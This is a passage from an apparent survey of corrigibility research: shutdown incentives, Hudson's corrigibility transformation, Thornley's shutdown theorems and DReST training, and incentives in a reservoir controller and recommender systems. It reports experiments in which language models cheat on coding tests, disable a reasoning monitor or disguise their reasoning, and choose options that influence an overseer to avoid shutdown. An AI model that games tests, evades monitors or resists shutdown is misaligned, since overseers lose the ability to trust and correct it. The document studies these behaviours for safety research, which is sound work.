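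In both tests, something changes the actions the agent executes, and each algorithm either accounts for these changes in both tests or ignores them in both. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to whether they learn about the policy they are following (on-policy) or the best policy they could follow (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt disagree, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

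Designers can get the right behavior in both tests by choosing how to record the agent's actions. If the record of a drunken step lists the action the agent attempted instead of the one it executed, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the change to an action depends solely on what the policy does in that state.

The same choice matters at the reservoir. Designers would want the controller to learn about a gate that jams, so in that case they should record the action it attempted. They want it to ignore the ban, so when the ban changes an action, they should record the one executed. If the record instead lists "flood" when the ban has forced an ordinary release, Q-learning estimates that flooding earns only 10 in an ordinary season. It then values an emergency more highly, and the controller again steers toward one.

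Other technical choices can have the same effect. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a neural-network agent based on Q-learning, and deliberately restricted it to targets that look one step ahead. They note that with three-step targets it quickly learns to avoid the whisky, because the longer targets include rewards from the actions the agent actually took. Longer targets would presumably also reflect a ban.

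Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are harder to classify. Leike and colleagues say these methods are not safely interruptible as they stand. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions in which the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. It ended with an expected reward of −0.54, below the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignored the modification and far below the evolution strategy's 0.55. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation of this result to future work.

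### Paying the agent as though it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gets an agent to plan as if its goal would never change by altering the goal itself. The method applies to updates, including shutdown, that people send through a designated channel. It converts a goal G, made up of a reward function and a discount factor, into a new goal as follows:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Each action now has two parts: a base action, such as a movement, and a decision to refuse or accept whatever update arrives.
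2. For each base action a, the agent predicts how much it would earn under G if it took a, refused any update and went on pursuing G. Write this as Q(s, a₀), where the subscript 0 stands for refusal.
3. The agent receives this prediction as its reward, even if it accepts the update. It receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and its discount factor is now 0. This makes the agent myopic, meaning that it cares only about the present reward.
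4. The agent receives a small bonus δ if it accepts.

The new reward is therefore Q(s, a₀) for refusing and Q(s, a₀) + δ for accepting.

Hudson illustrates this with a version of the off-switch test. Under G, the best plan is to walk straight to the target and refuse to shut down. Pressing the button that blocks shutdown requests comes second, because it takes time, and walking straight to the target but accepting shutdown comes last. The transformation gives both direct plans the value G assigns to walking straight there and refusing, then adds δ for accepting. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down when told. A penalty for refusing would have led it to press the button, and a large reward for shutting down would have given it a reason to provoke a shutdown request.

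This resembles training a myopic agent on a human's approval, except that the agent makes the prediction. An ordinary myopic agent rewarded with long-term predictions would not be enough, because if G favoured pressing the button, those predictions would favour it too. Free refusal removes that preference, since the agent has no reason to spend resources blocking a request that it can ignore without spending any.

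### What the theorem covers

Hudson's Theorem 3.1 shows that the transformed goal is corrigible, in the sense that the same actions would be best if updates were guaranteed never to change the agent's goal. This holds for any basic goal G, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The theorem also shows that, up to the first update request, an agent with the transformed goal expects to do as well under G as one that pursues G directly.

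The second part also requires an action to have the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, except that an update might not happen. People may break this condition by treating agents differently according to their goals, although Hudson expects them to cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent. In the main construction, Hudson also assumes that an agent pursuing G would prefer to refuse updates.

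Free refusal discourages the agent from blocking an update only when blocking it would require the agent to give something up. Otherwise, the agent is indifferent between blocking the update and allowing it, so Hudson advises designers to make disrupting the channel require at least a small sacrifice. The theorem also doesn't cover helpers that the agent builds. Hudson extends the method to them with a penalty for creating incorrigible agents, but this version assumes that designers know which actions create such agents.

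### Two gridworlds and a coding test

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile was a designated channel, whose signal the agent could refuse. The agent was supposed to press a button to disable the other tile, which was not a designated channel. A second button disabled the designated tile. Hudson trained five kinds of agent from 64 random starting points each, and tested them with different tiles active.

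When both tiles were active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of tests, about as often as a signal would arrive. No other agent exceeded 10 per cent. An agent that had no way to refuse learned to disable the designated tile in 62.5 per cent of tests, so the rule that it must obey seldom applied.

The comparison is weaker for the agent that Hudson offered a large reward for shutting down. Its reward was 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, yet it accepted only 9 per cent of the time. An agent that had learned to maximise reward would have accepted, so this result reflects incomplete learning. All five agents had also practised with actions that refused shutdown before the main training began.

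The second experiment rewarded agents for collecting both ripe and unripe fruit. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it had a 90 per cent chance of triggering an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of test runs, depending on how much fruit there was. A standard agent usually refused, accepting an update in about 5 per cent of runs.

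The agent that couldn't refuse avoided the trigger. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent, and its harvest of ripe fruit was also about a third smaller. The agent with a large reward for updates did nearly as well as the transformed agent where fruit was plentiful, but its acceptance rate fell to 74 per cent where fruit was scarce. Hudson reports that it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it to look for a supervised one, though it pursued updates less single-mindedly than its reward would have justified. This is the closest the experiment comes to steering towards an exception, since the agent sought out the event that changed its regime because it gained from the change.

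Hudson's third experiment used prompts instead of training. Three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, each attempted 64 coding problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, and warned that their code would not run if a monitor found this intention in their written reasoning. In the first version, they had no way to disable the monitor. In the second, they could disable it by writing a line to a settings file. The third kept that option but told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. The table gives the average for the three models, in per cent.

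| Result | No option to disable | Option to disable | Option to disable, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7 | 87.0 | 92.2 |
| Disabled the monitor | 0 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
| Disguised its reasoning | 16.2 | 17.3 | 0.1 |

When given the option to disable the monitor, GLM-5-Turbo did so every time, Kimi-K2.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of cases, and GPT-OSS-120B, which often refused the task, did so in 32.8 per cent. Under the transformed goal, only Kimi-K2.5 still disabled it, in 3.1 per cent of cases. Kimi-K2.5 also produced most of the disguised reasoning. Despite the disguises, the monitor detected nearly all the cheating under every prompt.

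These results show that the models could follow a fairly subtle instruction. They are poor evidence about incentives, because the prompt with the transformed goal also told the models outright to leave the monitor on. Hudson did not test this order alone, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the transformation's. The fall in disguised reasoning is more informative because the prompt did not explicitly prohibit it, although a model acting as though the monitor would be off has no need to hide its reasoning. Hudson suggests that training with the method would probably teach the behaviour more robustly, but has not tested this on language models.

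The models also kept cheating under the transformed goal. This is by design, because the method preserves the original plan and leaves it to people to stop the agent.

### Relying on an outside filter

A reservoir controller that plans as if it were always allowed to flood the farmland would depend on outside control in the same way. When h is below 12.5, it carries on and tries to flood the farmland in all of the 90 seasons in 100 that have no emergency. If the filter that enforces the ban misses one attempt in 100, the farmers can expect about one unlawful flood every 110 seasons.

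Ignoring the constraint makes the controller easier to filter in one respect. A controller trained with Q-learning plans as though its attempts succeed, so it doesn't look for weaknesses in the filter, whereas one trained with an evolution strategy would. But the filter still has to detect whether there is a real emergency and act before the gates open.

The controller may also waste effort on floods that never happen. If it had to give up 5 points each season to prepare the farmland for flooding, it would do so every season, because it expects to gain 10. Some preparations could do harm even if the filter worked perfectly. Orseau and Armstrong mention a related gap. If an agent knows it will be interrupted at two o'clock every night, people will want it to put its work in order first, but an agent that ignores interruptions won't do that. They say this may need a completely different solution.

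Hudson's method could replace the filter with a signal that the controller chooses to obey. In the simplest adaptation, the update is a ban on flooding, and the controller refuses it by flooding anyway. If the controller obeys, its reward is what it would get by ignoring the ban, plus δ. It would then have no reason to seek an emergency, and it would stop when told that flooding was forbidden. Someone would still have to send the signal correctly.

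### Refusing a law and declining a permission

An engineer can build a robot that can ignore a shutdown signal, so it makes sense to ask what the robot would earn by ignoring it. Breaking a law is different because it normally brings penalties. Suppose the fine for unlawful flooding takes K points off the controller's score. If the controller's predictions include the fine, flooding in an ordinary season earns 20 − K, and a real emergency becomes attractive because it removes the fine. Once K reaches 10, the controller values an ordinary season at 10 again, and its full incentive to steer returns.

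To ensure that the controller loses nothing from a refusal, designers would have to train it to predict what would happen if it could flood farmland without being punished. They could check this prediction only by breaking the law or using a simulator. The controller might also break the law by attempting a flood and failing, since many legal systems punish attempts.

Moral constraints raise a problem beyond prediction. Take an agent that may kill an innocent person only when enough lives are at stake, as in Alexander's objection to thresholds. If it plans as though killing were always allowed, it has no reason to put one more person in danger to reach the threshold. But it plans to kill whenever that would raise its score, and only the filter or the bonus for obeying prevents it. Designers who adopted the rule to get an agent that does not treat people this way would have removed one wrong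 incentive by building in the motive the rule was meant to exclude.

The difficulty is smaller if the update is the permission instead of the ban. An agent can usually decline a permission without penalty, because a permission does not require it to act. Designers could reward the controller's first step according to the reward it would receive if it declined every permission to flood, now and in later seasons. The controller would then not attempt forbidden floods, and its first steps would be the same as under an absolute ban, even when flooding is valuable only at high water. When it accepted a permission, its objective would change to one that rewards flooding in the usual way. As with the corrective reward, designers would have to apply the method again when the ban returned.

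Hudson's performance guarantee would not apply here, because it assumes that the agent would rather refuse the update, and an agent usually prefers to have a permission. For updates that an agent would welcome, Hudson suggests using the higher of its predicted values under acceptance and refusal. Here, that would put the value of gaining the permission back into the agent's planning and restore its incentive to influence whether the permission is granted.

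Declining can also do harm when the permitted act is needed to prevent a disaster. If flooding the farmland is the only way to save the dam, a controller that assumes it will refuse to flood predicts that the dam will be lost. This gives it a stronger reason to prevent emergencies, but it would also release water early when the real risk didn't justify it, because its plan leaves out the permission it would have to flood the farmland in a real emergency.

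## The case for other remedies: absolute rules, full pricing of harm, and missing preferences

The remedies described so far keep the exception and change how the agent plans around it. Designers could instead abolish the exception, so that the agent has no reason to steer towards it. They could count an emergency's harm in full, so that causing one no longer improves the agent's score. Or they could train an agent that has no preference between seasons with and without an emergency. Defenders of these ideas mostly write about catastrophes and shutdown, so applying them to the reservoir is again an inference.

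### A ban that never lifts

If the controller may never flood the farmland, it cannot gain permission to do so by causing an emergency, letting one happen or faking one. Its designers also don't need a compensating reward, a simulator or a causal diagram.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) defends absolute rules as a failsafe. Suppose an AI system decides to kill millions of innocent people because that would best serve its objective. Either people want this, or the system is misaligned, meaning it does not behave as people want. Designers should be far surer that they don't want mass killing than that they got the objective right. The system's decision is therefore strong evidence of misalignment, and a well-worded ban should improve its behaviour.

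Similar reasoning counts against exceptions. When an agent concludes that conditions now justify a forbidden act, it may be right, but it may also have misread the conditions, faked them or caused them. The exception lifts the rule just when the agent's reasons for breaking it most need checking. But a ban on killing millions would almost never need an exception, because people almost never want that done, whereas the reservoir's designers wrote their exception because they expect to need it. In an emergency that even an early release can't prevent, flooding the farmland might be the only way to save the dam, and a controller under an absolute ban would have to let the dam fail.

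Barrington's treatment of shutdown suggests a milder version. His agent would rather keep running, but it recognises an absolute duty not to interfere with its shutdown button and another duty to obey it, so designers don't have to balance its values until it is indifferent to shutdown. They could likewise keep the flooding exception but absolutely forbid the controller from steering towards an emergency, even though it might prefer one.

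Barrington admits that such an agent will look for loopholes. For instance, a ban on killing should not give an AI a reason to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. A ban on causing emergencies would not cover the controller that carries on at h = 15 to keep its permissions, but a ban on ever failing to prevent an emergency would force it to release water early every season, however slight the harm.

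### Permission through ignorance

Absolute rules need some tolerance for risk, since even driving to the supermarket might kill someone. Barrington's agent compares options by their expected deontic weight, which measures how far each option would uphold or violate the agent's duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. It rounds each expected weight to the nearest multiple of a number that depends on the context. The risk of a short drive rounds to zero, so the agent uses expected value to decide whether to go. An agent might split one killing into many small risks that each round to zero, so Barrington suggests finer rounding once the agent has taken some risk.

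In one example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber out of 100 at Amber. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which case he was in, he would not fire in either. But he doesn't know, so he faces a 1 in 100 risk of killing her. If that risk is treated as zero, the chance of saving many lives favours firing.

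Barrington uses the case to show that absolutists do not maximise expected value. The case also implies that Ronnie should avoid looking in the cylinder, because what he learned could bind him. His uncertainty is a trigger that he can control by not looking. A reservoir controller with an absolute duty not to drown anyone might also skip a check on whether the farmworkers have left, so designers would have to require the check separately.

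### Moral rules and safe behaviour

D'Alessandro doubts that moral rules make an AI safe. An abusive chatbot that only a few researchers use may be immoral but harmless, while a system that follows a plausible moral theory might endanger many people. He argues that advanced systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, and he looks for distinctive risks in several versions, including moderate ones that allow exceptions.

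D'Alessandro would put safety ahead of moral rules when the two conflict and the possible harm is extreme. Safety measures are usually reversible, whereas extinction is not. People also can't be confident that an AI is acting on correct moral principles. They would have to trust the rules themselves, the process that instilled them, the AI's ability to apply them, and its approximations when it can't apply them directly.

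A list of duties can't be relied on to prevent harms that the duties don't cover. A controller with a duty never to flood farmland, but no duty to save lives, breaks no rule when a dam fails above a town. This is not an objection to Barrington, who defends constraints only for their safety benefits and sets aside whether absolutism is true.

### Putting the whole harm into the score

Perhaps the reservoir controller steers only because its score leaves something out, and the exception is not at fault. When an emergency did 50 points of harm, counting all 50 in the score was enough to make the controller release water early. The figure needn't be exact, because half of it, 25, would still be above the 22.5 at which an early release becomes worthwhile.

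When the true harm is 15, the controller still steers by omission even if its score records all of that harm. But the score is still incomplete, because it omits the farmers' losses. If those losses are F, a complete score for flooding is 20 − F. When F is at least 10, flooding in an ordinary season is worth no more than an ordinary release, so the controller gains nothing by faking the gauge. It also gains nothing by causing a real emergency, even if flooding would then limit the damage, because limited damage cannot score higher than no damage. When F is below 10, flooding is worthwhile even with the farmers' losses counted. An agent with a complete score would therefore steer only to escape a ban that the same score does not support.

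The reply is that designers who could write such a score would hardly need the ban. As Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*, human preferences are complex, and no simple formula gives what people want in every situation. Barrington adds that even with a full list of what people care about, designers would have to train the system to respond to it. Designers often use a constraint because they cannot put a number on the harm. There is no market price for displacing a farming family, for example, as there is for lost crops.

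They could allow for this by recording far more harm than they expect. But with h at 1,000, the controller would give up as much as 79 points a season, equal to nearly eight ordinary releases, to avoid the 8 preventable emergencies in every 100 seasons. Barrington also warns against deliberately teaching an advanced AI false values. The AI may find evidence against them and discard them, or draw new conclusions from them. If it were taught that humans matter more than any number of happier beings, it might decide that human DNA is what matters and replace people with non-sentient creatures that have it. That danger is smaller when the inflated harm is a fixed number in the score than when the agent has to learn it as a fact.

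### When an agent will interfere with its own button

The third remedy comes from Thornley's work on agents that can influence their own shutdown. In what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, an agent has three actions. Leave lets people control the shutdown button, Prevent makes a press less likely, and Cause makes a press more likely. The actions change only the probability of a press, not what would happen if the button were or weren't pressed.

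A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. An agent weakly prefers one lottery to another if it ranks the first at least as high. Thornley's First Theorem has six premises:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
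- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: the agent doesn't mind if probability moves between two prospects to which it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X.

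An agent that meets these conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what would follow without a press, and Cause if it prefers what would follow a press. In outline, the proof is that the actions only move probability between the two prospects, and by Better Chances the agent wants more probability on the one it prefers.

If the event is an emergency instead of a button press, the theorem implies that a controller that prefers emergencies will cause them whenever it loses nothing by doing so. The inequality for steering gives the same result when the cost c is zero, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Thornley's Third Theorem adds that agents with even minimal patience will in some cases accept worse results early on to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will accept greater losses.

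### Why a missing preference is sturdier than indifference

An agent with no preference about the button would not be subject to the First Theorem, but Thornley's Second Theorem shows that lacking a preference is rare under ordinary assumptions. It adds Completeness, which requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Suppose an agent discovers 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts in a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

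Without Completeness, an agent can have a preferential gap between two options, meaning it weakly prefers neither to the other. An indifferent agent weakly prefers each to the other. A compensated controller that values an emergency and an ordinary season at 10 points each is indifferent, so an extra 0.1 points for the emergency makes it prefer emergencies. A controller with a preferential gap between the two can still have no preference after the same improvement. Small gains like this determined what the indifferent agents of Carey and Holtman did.

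Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility while treating the probabilities of different trajectory lengths as fixed. Such an agent gives up nothing to change those probabilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours preferential gaps, along with utilities under which no amount of one good outweighs another, as in Barrington's ranking of duty above value.

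### Rewarding an agent for varying its choice

Thornley treats preference as a matter of behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward, called DReST, that trains agents to choose at random between lengths of life. The agent plays a series of short episodes that look identical to it. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

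λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length.

For example, let λ be 0.9 and suppose the agent chose the short life in each of the first two episodes. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short life and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't tell which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Dividing by m stops the long life from earning a higher reward just because it lets the agent collect more coins.

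In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this reward in small grid worlds. An agent collected coins before it was due to shut down, and it could press a button to delay the shutdown. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B on 400 multiple-choice prompts about similar situations and tested it on 1,000 prompts with larger coin values.

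Usefulness in the table is the average fraction of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length of life it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose two lengths equally often. The figures are averages over five training runs, with agents tested on situations they had not met in training.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
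|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

The grid-world agents trained with the ordinary reward did better on the training worlds but worse on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice prevented overfitting, in which an agent learns details that don't carry over to new cases. The language model trained with the ordinary reward took the long life with the better coin on all 1,000 test prompts. The model trained with DReST took it 436 times and the best short life 564 times, and never chose an inferior coin.

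They then gave the language models 100 prompts with an option to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. This option had a higher expected reward overall but a lower one for any given shutdown time. The ordinary model chose it 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. But 47 per cent is close to chance, so the DReST model may have learned to answer at random.

Cullen and colleagues revised the study in July 2026, with two larger models and a test better suited to settling this question. Their post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes new prompts in which influencing shutdown again raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of life. DReST reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random answering would have moved both averages towards 0.5. The share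 of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59 per cent to under 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

A fully neutral agent would never have chosen that option, so the training only partly carried over. In other prompts, influencing shutdown improved the score for every length of life, so a neutral agent should have chosen it. Qwen tended to choose it, but Llama still tended to avoid it, as though it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. In the discussion of the post, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent's helpers will accept shutdown, but argued that such an agent would at least give up nothing to hide those helpers.

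### How much the theorem shows

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but questions its use as evidence that future AI might cause an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes after the order, whereas in Thornley's setting nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down.

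A shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing might be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may now want to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to defying the request, whatever the outcome. Such an agent would violate the premise that it is indifferent to manipulating the button.

Thornley grants that training agents to dislike manipulating the button could make that premise false, but he doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. Manipulation is a complex concept, and researchers can't yet reliably explain or predict what AI systems do. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of perfect alignment and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning. Thornley's argument seems more relevant to exceptions, where there may be no warning to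 heed. For example, nobody has asked the controller to do anything else when it carries on at h = 15.

Thorstad's second criticism is that a neutral agent can perform poorly because it does its best for each length of life but disregards its power to live longer. Someone makes a similar mistake if they decide not to pay taxes because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This ignores the effect of not paying on the chance of jail. In a grid world where a button extends the agent's life from two steps to five, a neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this out.

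### From length of life to trigger status

Designers could adapt POST to exceptions by replacing "same length of life" with "same trigger status". The controller would then have preferences between two seasons if both or neither had an emergency, but not if only one did. This adaptation is an inference from Thornley's proposal, and the experiments above did not test it. The table gives the controller's scores in each case.

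| First step | Season with an emergency | Season without one |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 19 − h | 9 |
| Carry on | 20 − h | 10 |
| Hold back | 19 − h | 9 |

Carrying on is better by 1 point in both columns, whatever the value of h. The controller never causes an emergency to gain permission, but it never prevents one either. Equalising value across the emergency had the same result. Neutrality suits shutdown because designers don't want an agent to influence when it happens, but they do want a controller to prevent floods. At h = 50, carrying on scores 6 and an early release scores 8.2, and the difference grows without limit as h rises.

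The outcome can be worse if some emergencies are more severe than others. Suppose that the 2 unavoidable emergencies do 100 points of harm each and all the others do 5. The average harm of an emergency is then 24 if the controller carries on, but only about 7 if it holds water back, because holding back adds 80 mild emergencies per 100 seasons. If the controller treats the chance of an emergency as fixed at 10 per cent, holding back appears to gain it about 0.7 points, so it would cause those extra emergencies. Thornley's theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions affect only the probability of the event.

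Trigger status also needs a careful definition. If it means a real emergency, the controller can fake the gauge in an ordinary season without changing the status, and gains 10 points. If it means having permission, faking the gauge changes the status, and the controller has no preference for doing so. But an emergency normally brings permission, so the controller still has no motive to prevent one. A random device that refused permission in 1 emergency out of 100 would separate emergencies from permission only slightly. The controller would then count the benefit of prevention only in those rare cases, and h would have to exceed about 1,100 before the controller released water early.

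Training would also be awkward. DReST rewards an agent for choosing each lifespan about equally often, so the adapted version would reward the controller for causing an emergency in about half of the training episodes where its choice decided whether one occurred. Designers could do this only in a simulator. Cullen and colleagues report Thornley's hypothesis that POST is relatively easy to instil, partly because how long an agent has run is easy to observe. An emergency that depends on a gauge or an official's judgement is harder to observe, and a mistake about whether one occurred in training would lead designers to reward the wrong choice.

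## Whether an agent without the incentive still changes the conditions

Most of these remedies remove the agent's reason for making the trigger more likely, but the agent can still make it more likely as a side effect of pursuing another goal. If deep water drives a turbine, a controller with a corrective reward still holds water back when h is low, so emergencies occur in 90 seasons out of 100 instead of 10. The controller gains nothing from the permission to flood, but it floods the farmland as often as a controller that held water back to get that permission.

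The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes such side effects. *Agent Incentives* points out that if an agent's utility doesn't depend on a variable, every optimal policy may affect that variable in the same way without the agent having any incentive to control it.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a broader concept, the impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy leaves that variable, on average, more than some threshold away from its value under a baseline policy. The graphical test requires only that the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision. No path has to run through the variable to the utility node, so an agent can have an impact incentive on a permission without having a control incentive on it.

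The size of an impact doesn't show whether it is harmful. In the reservoir example, suppose the baseline is carrying on, and each season counts as a distance of 1 if only one of the two policies, the controller's or the baseline, leads to an emergency. At h = 1, the controller with the turbine has an average distance of 0.80. At h = 50, a controller without a turbine releases water early and has an average distance of 0.08, an impact its designers want.

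### Stability

The stability that Farquhar and colleagues require protects a variable from side effects, but not necessarily from manipulation. They compare a variable that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box that stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet, but opens under the right pressure in the right places. They also compare stability to safety, rather than security, in computing. Making users type a phrase before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password guards against both.

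Stability can be refuted with one example of ordinary behaviour that isn't aimed at the variable but still leads to a bad outcome. Proving stability is much harder, because if a variable is open to manipulation, some sequence of actions does harm, and an agent could in principle perform that sequence for an unrelated reason. Any claim of stability therefore depends on how people expect the agent to behave. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They consider it plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

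The reservoir fails this test because the controller's ordinary work is moving the water that determines whether there is an emergency. A controller that chose its first step at random would face an average of 34 emergencies in 100 seasons, compared with 10 if it always carried on. A trigger such as a court order would be easier to isolate from an agent's work.

### A simulated recommender system

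Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation built by Krueger and colleagues to test the effect of removing an incentive. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it draws users at random, favouring the more loyal types, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The probability of a click equals the user's current interest in that type of article, and the network receives a reward of 1 for each click. A click also makes that type of user more loyal, and users become more interested in whatever the network shows them.

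The networks learned to predict users' interests over 2,000 steps in 20 environments. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favours networks whose users have become more predictable, so it creates an incentive to change users' tastes. The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they saw no harm in earning loyalty through good service.

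To remove the incentive, they changed the score that decided which networks to copy. They tried three baselines for the preferences used in that score:

- The fixed state kept the preferences that users had at the start.
- The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have developed if the articles had been chosen uniformly at random.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more attractive at every step.

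Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy stayed close to the ordinary system's, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended. None of the three added more than 15 per cent to training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves networks between groups of users, looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and led to more drift.

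Preferences still drifted under every baseline, and they drifted somewhat even when the articles were completely random. An accurate system shows users the same topics more often, which strengthens their existing interests whether or not the system benefits. The simulation shows that removing the incentive may leave part of the effect, and that this part can grow as the agent gets better at its task. It can't show how much real users would change, because it assumes that people come to like what they see.

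### Variables that always change together

Side effects can also resemble deliberate manipulation. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content a user would find most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender that ignores its influence on those views would still choose that content. The user's future views carry information about the reward, so the system changes them in a consistent direction even though it has no control incentive.

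*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how this can defeat a method designed to prevent manipulation. Carey and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would have received if users' opinions had not changed. The paper applies this method to a mobile game in which an algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent to maximise what the player then spends. It can choose a strong opponent with an ordinary longsword or an equally strong one with a flashy, expensive sword that works no better. Players who lose to the flashy sword overrate it and buy it. If the algorithm predicts purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword either way, so it has no incentive to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

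A second version of the example replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Losing to a mace raises the player's opinion of maces, but it also teaches the player how to use one. The algorithm now has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without coming to prefer them, and it has never observed such a player. Its data fit two explanations equally well. If purchases depend on the player's ranking, the method works. If they depend on the player's knowledge, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the mace, and chooses the opponent with the mace, as it would have under its original objective.

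More data may not solve the problem. The few players who learn about maces without changing their ranking could be unusual. If one is an artist who buys the mace for its looks, for example, the algorithm would treat everyone like the artist.

Something similar could happen at the reservoir. Under an enforced ban, the controller's records include successful floodings only from emergencies, when the water was high and flooding was allowed. The records fit both a model in which flooding earns 20 because it is allowed and one in which it earns 20 because the water is high. If the controller uses the second model, a path-specific objective that holds the permission fixed makes no difference, because the estimate doesn't use the permission. The controller still holds water back when h is below 8.75, as it did under the original exception. It has no control incentive on its permission, but it values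 high water, which always comes with permission.

Designers would need records of cases where the water was high but permission was not given. Occasionally refusing permission at random would provide some, and a simulator could provide more. Armstrong and Gorman note that Armstrong's original indifference method avoids the problem because it uses a random future event, which carries no information about anything the agent does now.

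In the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's post, researchers who had worked on control incentives agreed that an agent can still influence a variable it has no control incentive for. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than that of ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

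Holtman defended the method as a partial remedy. In his example, a system suggests five posts one at a time, and users leave if they don't click. Each cat post has a 50 per cent chance of a click. The first panda post has a 40 per cent chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes certain to click on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore receive an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts about 0.97. A system that ignores changes of opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cat posts. But if every available post changes opinions, the system will change them whatever it chooses. Holtman therefore prefers to say that the method suppresses the incentive.

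### What the diagram leaves out

The graphical test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with two diagrams of the same situation that give every outcome the same probability under every policy. One lacks the arrow from a variable to the utility, so it wrongly shows no control incentive on that variable. Designers could not find the missing arrow by comparing policies and would have to change the variable directly.

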